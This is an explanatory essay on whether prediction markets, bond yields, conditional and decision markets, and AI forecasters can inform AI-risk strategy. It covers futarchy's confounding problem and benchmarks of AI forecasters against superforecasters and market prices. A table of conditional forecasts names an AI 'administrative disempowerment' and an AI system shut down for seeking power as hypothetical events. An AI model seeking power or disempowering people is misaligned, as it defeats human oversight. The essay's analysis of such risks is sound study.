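Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how bond markets react to AI news. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, US government bond yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later.

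Andrews and Farboodi then used Metaculus to classify each release. They counted it as good news for AI progress if the median forecast date for general AI moved earlier in the surrounding weeks (17 releases), and as bad news if the date moved later (13 releases). Yields fell clearly only around the good-news releases. Yields should have risen there if faster progress simply meant faster growth, as in Chow and colleagues' theory.

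To test whether this could be chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After an adjustment for the number of bonds tested, the probability of a change as large as the one around the good-news releases was 0.7% in windows of 15 trading days on each side of the date, and 4% with 30 days. A stricter test that kept the release dates fixed and shifted the bond data gave 3% and 12%. The result also held after controlling for economic surprises and stock-market volatility. But 16 of the 30 dates fell in 2025, often so close together that their windows overlapped, and dropping certain sets of two or three dates made the result statistically insignificant.

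It is harder to say what investors were thinking. In the simplest model, the average release lowered either the consumption growth they expected, by 0.049 percentage points a year, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or total abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points. If the second change were the whole explanation, investors in 2022 would have had to put the chance of an extreme outcome at about 26% or more per decade, then largely stop expecting one while AI was improving quickly. Andrews and Farboodi find the figures surprisingly large and turn to other explanations.

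One explanation for the fall in yields is Maresca's, that AI leaves the buyers of safe bonds poorer. Another is that AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and they save much of the gain, partly in bonds. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest a third, that faster growth would improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. The price of insurance against a US default barely changed around the releases, which is some evidence against this third explanation. None of the three explains why yields fell after good news but did not rise after bad news.

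Björkegren (2025) found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that yields fell around releases of models that companies kept to themselves, but rose around releases of models that anyone could download. Whether yields rise or fall may therefore depend on who is likely to profit from the technology as well as on how fast it improves.

These studies make it likely that bond investors pay attention to AI, but they undermine the use of interest rates as a forecast. If news of faster progress lowers yields, moderate yields are no longer good evidence that investors think AGI is far away. The bond study also relies on Metaculus to tell good news from bad, so a strategist can't treat its results as independent confirmation of Metaculus's dates.

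### Shorter bets on a distant question

Several proposals would let people bet on a distant question without waiting for the answer. One replaces a single ten-year contract with a chain of one-year contracts. Each contract pays the price at which the next one is trading when it expires, except the last, which pays according to the event.

How much a chain of contracts helps depends on whether traders trust the later prices. If they expect next year's price of the 3% event to be accurate, they will keep this year's price at or below 6.7%, compared with a limit of 34.5% for a single contract. If they expect next year's price to be as wrong as traders will tolerate, the errors add up along the chain, and the limit for the first contract returns to 34.5%. A chain therefore works much like early resale, though it may attract people who dislike holding a contract with a distant deadline. It doesn't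 help price extinction, because the final contract can never pay anyone who correctly bet on extinction.

A simpler design pays traders according to someone else's later forecast, such as the Metaculus date for AGI a year from now. If next year's forecasters will know more and use that knowledge sensibly, predicting their forecast is a good way to predict the event. But the Metaculus date has swung by years within months. A trader who expected such a swing would have been right to bet on the date she thought Metaculus would show, even if she was sure that AGI would come sooner.

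Bets on a forecast also give people a reason to distort it. Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* reports that the price of a contract on Christ's return in 2026 rose after a second contract opened on whether that price would go above 5%, apparently because people were betting on the second contract. Under the market-maker formula from the discussion of thin trading, raising a price from 3% to 5% costs only $208 even when *b* is $10,000. If a contract on next year's AGI forecast drew much money, the forecast would need far better protection against manipulation.

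### Payment without an answer

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that never has to observe the event. People give their probabilities one after another, and each can see the earlier answers. After every answer, the market has some chance of closing. Nearly everyone then gets paid according to how close their answer was to the final one. If *f* is the final probability and *a* is someone's answer, the score is:

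*f* ln *a* + (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *a*)

This score is highest when *a* equals *f*. With a final probability of 10%, someone who said 10% scores −0.33 and someone who said 2% scores −0.41. The idea is that the last person has seen everyone else's information, so their forecast can substitute for the actual outcome. Because nobody knows who will be last, nobody can safely just repeat earlier forecasts.

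This design removes both main obstacles. It can pay people the same afternoon, so they lose no interest on their money and can spend their winnings even if AI later kills everyone. Its weakness is that nothing outside the group corrects its answers. Srinivasan and colleagues show that answering honestly is profitable under their assumptions about what people know and how they expect others to behave. But if everyone expects the last answer to be 1% because that sounds respectable, they earn the most by saying 1% too.

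*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a 2024 review, is sceptical of the broader idea and calls an ordinary market that resolves to its own final price "a bubble without a fundamental value". It discusses a market on whether scientific results would hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. The market got 75% of the outcomes right, and its organisers paid traders according to the final prices because the experiments were taking too long. This isn't evidence that self-resolving markets work, because the traders had expected to be paid according to the real outcomes.

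Reciprocal scoring is a related method that needs no market. It scores forecasters on how closely they predict what a separate group of skilled forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to look for arguments and evidence that other careful people would find convincing, but it also penalises anyone who is right before the others. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of the mathematics result it achieved in 2025. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who had expected that result would have scored better by answering 2.3% than by giving their own estimate.

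This is a serious drawback for AI risk, because a strategist needs to discover the errors that well-regarded forecasters share. Both methods are better for learning what informed people think than for learning whether they are right. That can still be useful to a grantmaker who would otherwise rely on the opinions of a few friends.

### Bets repaid in advance

Two people who disagree about whether humanity will go extinct can still bet on it if the doubter pays first. Suppose the doubter gives the believer $100 now, and the believer agrees to pay back a larger sum in ten years if humanity is still around. The believer can then spend the money before the disaster they expect.

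The doubter could have turned the $100 into $148 at 4% a year, so the repayment must be at least $148. If the believer also values money at 4% a year and thinks the chance of extinction is *p*, she will agree to repay up to $148/(1 − *p*). That limit is about $164 if *p* is 10%, and $296 if *p* is 50%. If she agrees to repay $200, she is behaving as though the chance is at least 26%.

Such a bet forces a believer to give up something, which a survey answer does not. But it is a loan from the doubter to the believer, so it has a smaller version of the problem with interest rates. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years raises the yearly rate on the loan only from 4% to 5.1%. People routinely borrow at higher rates because they are short of cash, and lenders charge more when they doubt that the borrower will repay. The doubter has to trust someone who expects the world to end to have $164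 ready in ten years. An exchange could hold collateral to guarantee the payment, but that would tie up the believer's own money and leave her nothing extra to spend before the end.

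## Can markets show what a policy or research programme would change?

To choose between actions, a government or grantmaker needs to know how each would change the chance of an AI catastrophe. An ordinary market gives only the chance of an event, allowing for whatever traders expect people to do, so even a perfectly accurate price would not show how to prevent a catastrophe. For example, Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium* gave a 23% chance of an enforced halt to frontier AGI development before 2034. A campaigner could use that price to judge whether the cause is hopeless, but not whether a moratorium would make anyone safer.

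### How a conditional market works

A conditional market is meant to fill this gap by refunding trades if its condition isn't met. Suppose a trader pays 12 cents for a Yes share in a market on whether an AI catastrophe will happen if governments sign a safety treaty. If they don't sign one by the deadline, the exchange cancels the trade and returns the 12 cents. If they do, the share pays $1 in the event of a catastrophe and nothing otherwise. A second market covers the case where governments sign no treaty, and people compare the two prices.

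Let *t* be the chance of a treaty and *c* the chance of catastrophe given a treaty. Bets are refunded if there is no treaty, so a buyer at price *x* expects to make *t* × (*c* − *x*). This is zero when *x* equals *c*, however unlikely the treaty is.

Errors do become less profitable to correct when the treaty is unlikely. If the treaty's probability *t* is 14%, a trader who spots a ten-cent error expects to earn only 1.4 cents per share. If the right price is 15 cents and the market ties up money for a year that could earn 4% elsewhere, traders have no reason to correct any price between about 12 and 34 cents. In an ordinary market, that range would be 14 to 18 cents.

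Hanson's 2002 talk *Conditional Markets* showed how to get the same number without refunds. The exchange splits each dollar into four contracts, one for each combination of decision and outcome, and only the contract for the combination that happens pays out. Dividing the price of "treaty and catastrophe" by the combined price of the two treaty contracts gives the probability of catastrophe given the treaty. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) recommends this kind of combined market over refunds. Such a market also shows how likely the treaty is.

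Hanson first described in 1999 how such prices could inform decisions, and he soon named a form of government based on them "futarchy". Citizens would vote on a measure of what they want, such as national welfare. Traders would bet on that measure under each proposed policy, and the government would adopt the policy for which prices implied the best outcome.

### A helpful treaty that looks harmful

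Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI warning incident, which would both frighten governments and show that AI is more dangerous than people had thought. The treaty reduces the risk of catastrophe whether or not there is an incident:

| | Incident | No incident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this kind of world | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that the treaty passes | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of catastrophe without the treaty | 30% | 5% |
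| Chance of catastrophe with the treaty | 20% | 3% |

The treaty passes in 14% of all worlds (10% with an incident and 4% without). The chance of catastrophe in those worlds is (0.10 × 20% + 0.04 × 3%) / 0.14, or about 15%. The treaty does not pass in the other 86% of worlds (10% with an incident and 76% without), where the chance of catastrophe is (0.10 × 30% + 0.76 × 5%) / 0.86, or about 8%.

The two markets should therefore trade at 15 and 8 cents, and both prices would be correct. But a policymaker who took the gap as the treaty's effect would think the treaty nearly doubles the risk, when adopting it in every world would reduce the risk from 10% to 6.4%.

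The incident is a confounder, something that affects both the action and the outcome. About 71% of the worlds with a treaty had an incident, compared with 12% of those without, so comparing the prices mostly means comparing dangerous worlds with safe ones.

The direction of the error is sometimes predictable. Governments are more likely to restrict AI when it looks dangerous, which makes restrictions look worse than they are. If the treaty market had the lower price despite this bias, that would be fairly good evidence that the treaty helps. Voluntary audits probably look better than they are, since careful companies are more likely to request them.

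### Dynomight's objection

The pseudonymous writer Anders_H made the general point in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), and Dynomight compared conditional markets with observational studies in medicine in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022). The best-known version of the argument is Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, published in June 2025.

Dynomight distinguishes P(A|B), the chance of A in worlds where B happens, from P(A|do(B)), the chance of A if someone makes B happen. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest the vitamin itself does little. Decisions can also reveal hidden motives. If the chair of Tesla's board fired Elon Musk, traders might infer that she hates him and will damage the company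 in other ways.

Dynomight uses an example with two coins to argue that letting the market make the decision also fails, even though nobody's hidden motives can then affect it. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. When trading ends, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 per share if it lands heads, and refunds bets on the other coin.

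Coin A is the better choice, but coin B's price will be higher if traders might find out whether it always lands heads or always lands tails. Earlier buyers collect $1 if traders learn that it always lands heads, and get a refund if they learn that it always lands tails, because its price then collapses.

Suppose trading ends at an unpredictable moment, there is a chance *q* that the truth comes out first, and coin B has a chance *h* of being the heads coin. As long as coin B's price is the higher one while the truth is hidden, buyers break even at:

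*x* = *h* / (1 − *q* + *qh*)

If *q* is 50%, coin B trades at about 74 cents. Even a trick coin with only a 45% chance of heads would trade at 62 cents, more than coin A, so whenever the truth stayed hidden, the organiser would flip a coin that is 15 percentage points less likely to land heads. A grantmaker who funded whichever research programme had the higher price could make the same mistake, choosing a speculative programme that will prove either excellent or useless over a dependable one with a better average chance of success.

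Dynomight also offers a proof that no change to the payouts can fix this, as long as the market refunds all bets when the price ends too low. Suppose two traders each think a market on a coin has a 50% chance of going ahead, and give the coin a 60% chance of heads if it does. If it doesn't, one puts the chance of heads at 40% and the other at 10%. Their overall estimates are 50% and 35%, but they should bid the same amount, because they disagree only about cases in which everyone gets a refund.

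### Hanson's reply

Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, turned the coin example into a play-money market and revealed what coin B was a day before the close. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a newsletter article, reports that coin B quickly rose to 90%. Another user tried to fix the gap with additional markets but failed. Dynomight had correctly predicted the distortion, though the market's prices were accurate by the time it closed.

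Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), accepts that prices in the coin examples are badly biased, but replies that this bias arises only when new information appears after traders set a price and before the decision. Without that new information, coin B would trade at 59 cents and lose. He therefore recommends announcing the time of the decision and letting people with inside information trade before then. If the right time is unclear, the organiser can hold a new market at each possible decision time and include "wait" as an option.

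A commenter on Dynomight's post defended the markets differently. In the commenter's example, a market on cancer treatments includes amputating the left leg, which is the best treatment only if scans show something rare. Traders can safely bid up the price of amputation while it is far from winning, since they will probably get a refund. Once it gets close to winning, they sell because they might have to pay for a bad bet. The prices of unlikely options would then be too high, but the top choice could still be right. This defence seems sound only when traders know that no more information will arrive before the decision. If they can't predict when the market will close, the worse coin can keep the highest price.

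Hanson has also argued that the problem is rare. His post *Decision Selection Bias* considers a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive, when the board knows exactly what the shares would be worth either way and traders don't. He constructed a case where following the prices leads to the wrong choice, then varied the correlation between the two share values and found that most cases did not have this problem. But these share values are hypothetical, whereas policies on AI risk are usually responses to signs of danger, so a confounder like the one in the treaty example is likely.

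When Dynomight asked whether Hanson was claiming that prices converge on causal effects, Hanson declined to take a position on which kind of probability decisions need. The newsletter compares the flaw to gerrymandering, which designers of a system must guard against but which is not a reason to abandon the system. That is a reasonable view of futarchy, where someone designs the decision process. But it is little help to someone reading a market price on a treaty, because governments will negotiate the treaty however they like.

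### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to run separate markets for the cases with and without an incident. In the treaty example, the prices would be 20 cents with the treaty and 30 cents without it if an incident occurred, and 3 and 5 cents if none did. Together, these prices would show the treaty's true effect, but the four markets would divide trading that is already thin, and the market conditional on a treaty and no incident would have a 96% chance of ending in refunds.

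Someone also has to identify the right confounder. Suppose half of all incidents are severe. After a severe incident, the treaty passes 80% of the time and reduces the risk from 50% to 34%. After a mild one, it passes 20% of the time and reduces the risk from 10% to 6%. The averages are the same as before, but the markets conditional on an incident would trade at about 28 cents with the treaty and 18 cents without it, so the treaty would look harmful again.

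If the decision comes immediately after trading, traders already know whether there has been an incident and how bad it was, which deals with many confounders at once. But the prices are then too late for anyone planning years ahead. Governments may also have classified evidence that traders lack. Hanson proposes letting officials trade, but exchanges ban insider trading.

Even if traders know everything relevant, choosing the option with the highest market price can reward dishonesty. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that under such a rule, no method of scoring forecasts always makes honest forecasting a trader's best strategy. According to *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm showed that a fully informed trader may profit by getting a worse option chosen.

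For example, suppose a funder will support whichever of two research programmes has the higher price. Programme A trades at 78 cents and has an 80% chance of success, while programme B trades at 40 cents and has a 70% chance. Under the market-maker formula with *b* at $10,000, a trader who knows these chances and trades last expects to earn only about $12 by correcting A's price. She expects to earn about $1,600 by pushing B up to 79 cents, which would make the funder choose the worse programme.

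*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a remedy in which the organiser gives every option some chance of selection and multiplies its payoffs by the inverse of that chance. If an option has a 2% chance, its payoffs are 50 times larger, so traders have the same incentive to bet honestly on it as on any other. The organiser must be able to afford those payoffs and must sometimes choose an option that looks bad.

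Making the decision at random also removes confounding. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, all bets are refunded and the decision-maker chooses freely. If it lands on 20, the bets count and a coin flip decides. Because the bets count only when the choice is random, prices show the effect of the action. In the treaty example, the prices would be 6.4 cents with the treaty and 10 cents without it.

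Hanson thinks randomly rejecting changes does much less harm than randomly adopting them, so he proposes rejecting at random about 5% of those that would otherwise pass. One of his readers asked whether the market would have to count only the random decisions, and the treaty example shows that it would. If the no-treaty market counted every world without a treaty, the random rejections would raise its price only from 7.9 to 8.0 cents. If it counted only the random rejections, it would trade at about 23 cents. Comparing that with the treaty market's 15 cents shows the treaty's true effect in worlds where governments want one.

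*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* would make random decisions even rarer, at one in 1,000. To keep research worthwhile, the organiser could raise the subsidy from $10,000 to $10 million, which it would get back 99.9% of the time. But tying up $10 million for a year would forgo $400,000 in interest at 4%. Commenters suggest buying insurance for the rare payout, or running 1,000 markets with the same money and letting only one count. Without the larger subsidy, manipulation would be almost free. When *b* is $10,000, a manipulator's expected loss from pushing a true 50% to 90% would fall from $5,108 to about $5.

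Governments won't decide at random whether to sign a treaty, so randomisation suits grantmakers better. Dynomight's 2022 post, as quoted by a commenter, suggests gathering about 100 proposals for randomised trials, funding 5% of them at random, and using the market's predictions to decide about the rest. An AI safety funder could adapt this to research programmes. The funder would need an outcome that somebody can check within a few years. It would also need markets on what happens without the grant, since a strong team may find money elsewhere.

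### Tests of markets that decide

The largest careful test used a market to choose which scientific studies to repeat. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) gave 162 social scientists $50 each to bet on whether 41 published results would hold up. The researchers repeated the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two of the other 17 at random. They divided the payoffs for each repeated study by its probability of being selected.

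Ten of the top 12 results replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.505, which Holzmeister and colleagues call suggestive evidence under their strict standard. The result shows that traders can make useful forecasts when their prices determine which bets pay out. But repeating a study does not change whether its finding is true, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well prices measure a policy's effects.

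Manifold users also used futarchy to play rock-paper-scissors. In each round they played the move with the highest price, against an opponent who had already chosen and could bet to mislead them. They won 4–3, but according to the newsletter this was probably not a meaningful test. Someone choosing moves at random would win such a match half the time.

### Conditional questions about AI

Few people have answered the public conditional questions on AI. From late 2023 to the end of 2024, Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* posed about 60 conditional questions on various subjects. One was about the chance of an AI treaty between the United States and China, with and without a US ban or forced sale of TikTok. The 11 forecasters gave the treaty a 1% chance with a ban and 5% without. The condition came true and there was no treaty, so Metaculus scored the 1% forecast and annulled the 5% forecast. Nobody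 can check whether the ban made any difference, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

Manifold users wrote several markets on SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. One, *Assuming SB 1047 is passed, will the "compute threshold" of 10^26 flop*, was about whether lawmakers would later raise that threshold. Another, listed on Manifold's *Will California pass an AI safety bill*, was about whether AI would cause $500 million in damage by the end of 2026 if the bill became law. The second is closer to what a legislator would want to know, but only alongside a matching market for the case without the law. Manifold's *Will California Senate Bill 1047 be enacted before October 1, 2024?* resolved to No, so neither market's condition was met.

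The most ambitious set came from a Forecasting Research Institute study. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find events that would greatly change their views on AI risk, and produced 75 questions. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) paired four of the most informative with the question of whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human* covered the same events, apparently with only two traders. Three of its pairs were:

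| Event | Chance of near-extinction if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an "administrative disempowerment" before 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Somebody shuts down an AI system for seeking power before 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030 | 13% | 5% |

These prices are barely consistent. The overall chance of near-extinction must lie between the two figures in each row, so it is at least 13% according to the second row and at most 13% according to the third. Both can be true only if it is certain that nobody will ever shut down an AI system for seeking power and that revenue will keep doubling.

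The second row has the same problem as the treaty. If it showed a causal effect, shutting down a power-seeking AI would more than triple the risk of near-extinction. The estimate is probably higher because a shutdown would reveal that such systems exist. McCaslin and colleagues wanted warning signs, and a conditional probability is the right number for that purpose. If a shutdown happened, a strategist could reasonably raise their estimate of the risk and still be glad that the system was turned off.

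## Are AI forecasters a better source than the market?

Few people bet on the questions that matter most for AI strategy, but anyone can now ask an AI forecaster one of these questions and get a probability within minutes. On short-term questions, the best of these systems are about as accurate as the best human forecasters. There is much less evidence that they are more accurate than the price in a busy market, and in the best-known test they receive a market price before they answer.

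### From a language model to a probability

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, with software that takes it through a research procedure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a leading system from the company Cassi AI. The system breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for recent documents and filters out irrelevant or outdated ones. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final probability.

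Pooling several forecasts is standard practice. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by Metaculus, found that 86% of the winning systems in one of its tournaments did so. Winners called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with seven for the others. Some designers then correct the pooled probability with the same kind of formula that Le fitted to market prices. This correction improved the Brier scores of Metaculus's bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

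Language models forecast badly without research. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) averaged the answers of 15 models that had no access to recent information. On 208 Manifold questions, the averaged answers had a Brier score of 0.266 (lower is better), which is worse than always answering 50%. Manifold's prices from August 2025, when the newest model's training data ended, had a Brier score about half as high as the models'.

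*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes asking an AI forecaster from FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecaster took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance. A system from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement is reassuring, but nobody will know until 2040 whether they were right.

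### Tests against people

The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, converts Brier scores into an index:

(1 − √Brier score) × 100

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports forecasting scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI forecasters, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. On this scale, always answering 50% earns 50 points and a perfect forecaster earns 100.

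In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead. By July 2026, the institute judged that several AI systems had probably caught up. The comparison between superforecasters and the top system, Cassi's, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time.

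The comparison has a serious weakness, because the superforecasters forecast only once, in July 2024, while the AI systems have been answering newer questions. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although discussion and updating normally make them more accurate. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but its objection is sound.

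Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments avoid this weakness, because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. A team of ten professional forecasters competes against the ten best bots, and in spring 2026 Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. On yes-or-no questions, each point in the table is a difference of roughly 1% in the probability that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

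| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, which implies the interval in the last row. The professionals' lead of 0.26 points is therefore no evidence that they were better. But the tournament was too small to show that the teams were equal, since either team could really be several points better. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

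Results in the Metaculus Cup, where people and AI systems compete individually on about 50 questions, are similar. Preseen's system came third in spring 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, AI systems held first place and four more of the top ten places in the unfinished summer Cup. De Neufville works with Preseen. Rankings depend heavily on luck, and only two of the ten highest-ranked people from the spring were also in the top ten partway through the summer.

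### Why trading profits are weaker evidence

Preseen's founder told Alexander that the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. That is a compounded gain of more than 5% a day, which would be hard to achieve by luck alone. However, the founder is selling the product, and founders whose AI lost money have no reason to mention it.

Even if the figure is exact, it doesn't show that the AI's forecasts are generally better than market prices. A trader can choose a few mispriced contracts out of thousands and ignore the rest, whereas a strategist needs an answer to a particular question. An AI can also profit by checking hundreds of markets a week and trading on errors before anyone else notices them. The founder did not expect to repeat the result, because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits and similar systems had begun to compete for the rest.

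### Do they beat the price?

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and a platform run by the research organisation RAND. On these questions, all participants see the price (or the crowd's forecast) from ten days before the answers are due, as the superforecasters did, so they can get a good score by copying it.

Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that submitting the market price unchanged would earn about 70.9 points on these questions. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, so both appear to add something to the price. Most other forecasters do not. The institute's own basic models averaged 51.5 points without the price and 68.1 when given it, so they would have scored higher by submitting the price itself.

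Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Tested alone, Cassi's advantage over the market has a p-value of 0.004, and the superforecasters' advantage has a p-value of 0.017. Dominus argues that it is fair to test these two alone because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

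The tests used the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price participants saw, so they were a little too strict. But even against the older price, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than simply copying that price would have.

A forecaster can closely match the market without copying it. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, but a very accurate independent forecaster would also end up close to an accurate price. A better test is whether a forecast helps someone who already knows the price.

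*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, ran this test on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It fitted one formula that predicted outcomes from the market price alone and another that also used a forecast. Adding a language model's forecast raised the average probability assigned to the actual outcome by only about 0.1% in relative terms, and this gain did not grow over two years. Adding a superforecaster's forecast raised it by about 9%, though this figure comes from a single round. The models mostly worked from simple prompts. Systems with research tools did slightly better, but the preprint treats that result as fragile.

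*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Its system beat the market consensus on ForecastBench but was slightly less accurate than prices in a set of more liquid markets. In those markets, the most accurate forecast was a weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI. If the price is 30 cents and the AI's forecast is 45%, the average is 35%. The ForecastBench questions had already resolved when the system answered them, so some information about the outcomes may have leaked into its searches. A live test on 64 markets was too small to show whether the system or the price was more accurate.

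How long a contract has been open also matters. *TimeSeek* compared ten models' forecasts with market prices at five points during each of 150 contracts on US-regulated exchanges. Soon after the contracts opened, Claude had the best Brier score, about 17% lower than the market's (lower is better). Near the close, every model's score was at least 70% higher than the market's. The models also tended to add information when the outcome was uncertain and to make forecasts worse when it was fairly clear.

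Good Judgment summarises a Financial Times test in which an AI forecaster matched the market on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. But in explaining one forecast, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", which makes it hard to tell skill from copying. Anyone who treated that forecast as confirmation of the market price would have counted much of the same evidence twice.

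These results suggest that a strategist should generally trust the price over an AI forecast in a busy market close to resolution. In a new or thin market, as many markets for AI contracts are, the AI forecast may deserve at least as much weight as the price. No study cited here tests this on AI contracts specifically.

### What they add

AI forecasters' largest advantage is that they can answer questions no exchange lists. A grantmaker can ask whether a particular research team will publish a working method within two years, without waiting for traders to take an interest. Hiring human superforecasters to answer it could cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. In the Metaculus tournament with the prize-winning bots, the top 15 winners spent about $1.40 per question.

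Putting near-identical questions to AI forecasters costs only a little more money, so it is practical to ask the same question in many forms. A strategist could request forecasts for ten definitions of AGI and every year from 2027 to 2040, then look for contradictions like the one in the Kalshi series.

Unlike a market price, an AI forecast also comes with reasons. De Neufville points out that decision-makers need to know what would make an outcome more or less likely, which they can't learn from a single probability. With an AI forecast, they can check the cited documents and ask for a new forecast if a document turns out to be wrong. But as Harford notes, language models, like human experts, are good at giving plausible justifications for their own conclusions, so a persuasive explanation is not evidence that the forecast is accurate. He also thinks people who outsource a forecast lose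 much of what they would have learned by working through it.

### The questions nobody has tested

AI forecasters' good results are for questions that resolve within weeks or months. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists other kinds of questions on which their accuracy is still unproven.

The first is conditional questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is if governments sign a treaty. An AI forecaster can answer these without refunding bets or dividing a small pool of traders. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new benchmark.

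Causal questions are harder still, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the other policy. One approach is to ask for a separate forecast for every combination of the factors that might distort the comparison. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel. An AI system could handle that many, but the user would still have to think of the right factors.

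The institute is testing whether such forecasts work in Freeciv, a free strategy game based on Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcome differs. Success there would be encouraging, though real governments don't operate under fixed rules like the game's.

Questions about the distant future have no comparable test. In July, Alexander asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. He admitted that he was discounting the forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views. His reason was that the question was unlike those on which the systems had done well. That is a fair reason for doubt, but it would apply equally to forecasts he liked.

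### Bias about AI progress

Alexander's list also includes forecasts of AI itself, where AI forecasters seem to underestimate progress, as humans tend to. He reports that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI's result on one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, came in September. One miss at 5% is weak evidence of a bias, and some experts doubt that AI is an exception to normal forecasting methods.

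There is still good reason to suspect that AI forecasters are biased. A model's training data ends months or years before it makes a forecast, so its general knowledge of what AI can do is out of date. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that searching for recent news reduces this problem but does not remove it.

The instructions given to AI forecasters may make the bias worse. Metaculus tells its bots in its standard instructions that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This advice is sensible for most political questions, but it could lead a model to underestimate change in a field that moves as fast as AI. A strategist could test for this by running the same question with and without the instruction. Asking a second AI forecaster would be less informative, since it may have the same outdated training data and similar instructions.

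### When everyone consults the same models

The average of many estimates is accurate only if people's errors tend to cancel out. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) warns that the errors will not cancel out if decision-makers consult a few AI models with the same biases. Switching to another company's model does not help if its errors are similar.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the problem in artificial markets. When copies of one model answered the same questions, their errors had an average correlation of 0.68. By the formula for correlated questions given earlier, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and adding more copies can't raise that above about 1.5. A market of ten copies got 67.6% of questions right, while one copy working alone got 70.2%.

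The same arithmetic could apply to real traders. Suppose 1,000 people each make an estimate that is typically off by 20 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average is typically off by only 0.6 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.68 because they all use the same model, the average is typically off by about 16.5 points. Such a market could have high volume and hundreds of participants but reflect little more than one model's forecast.

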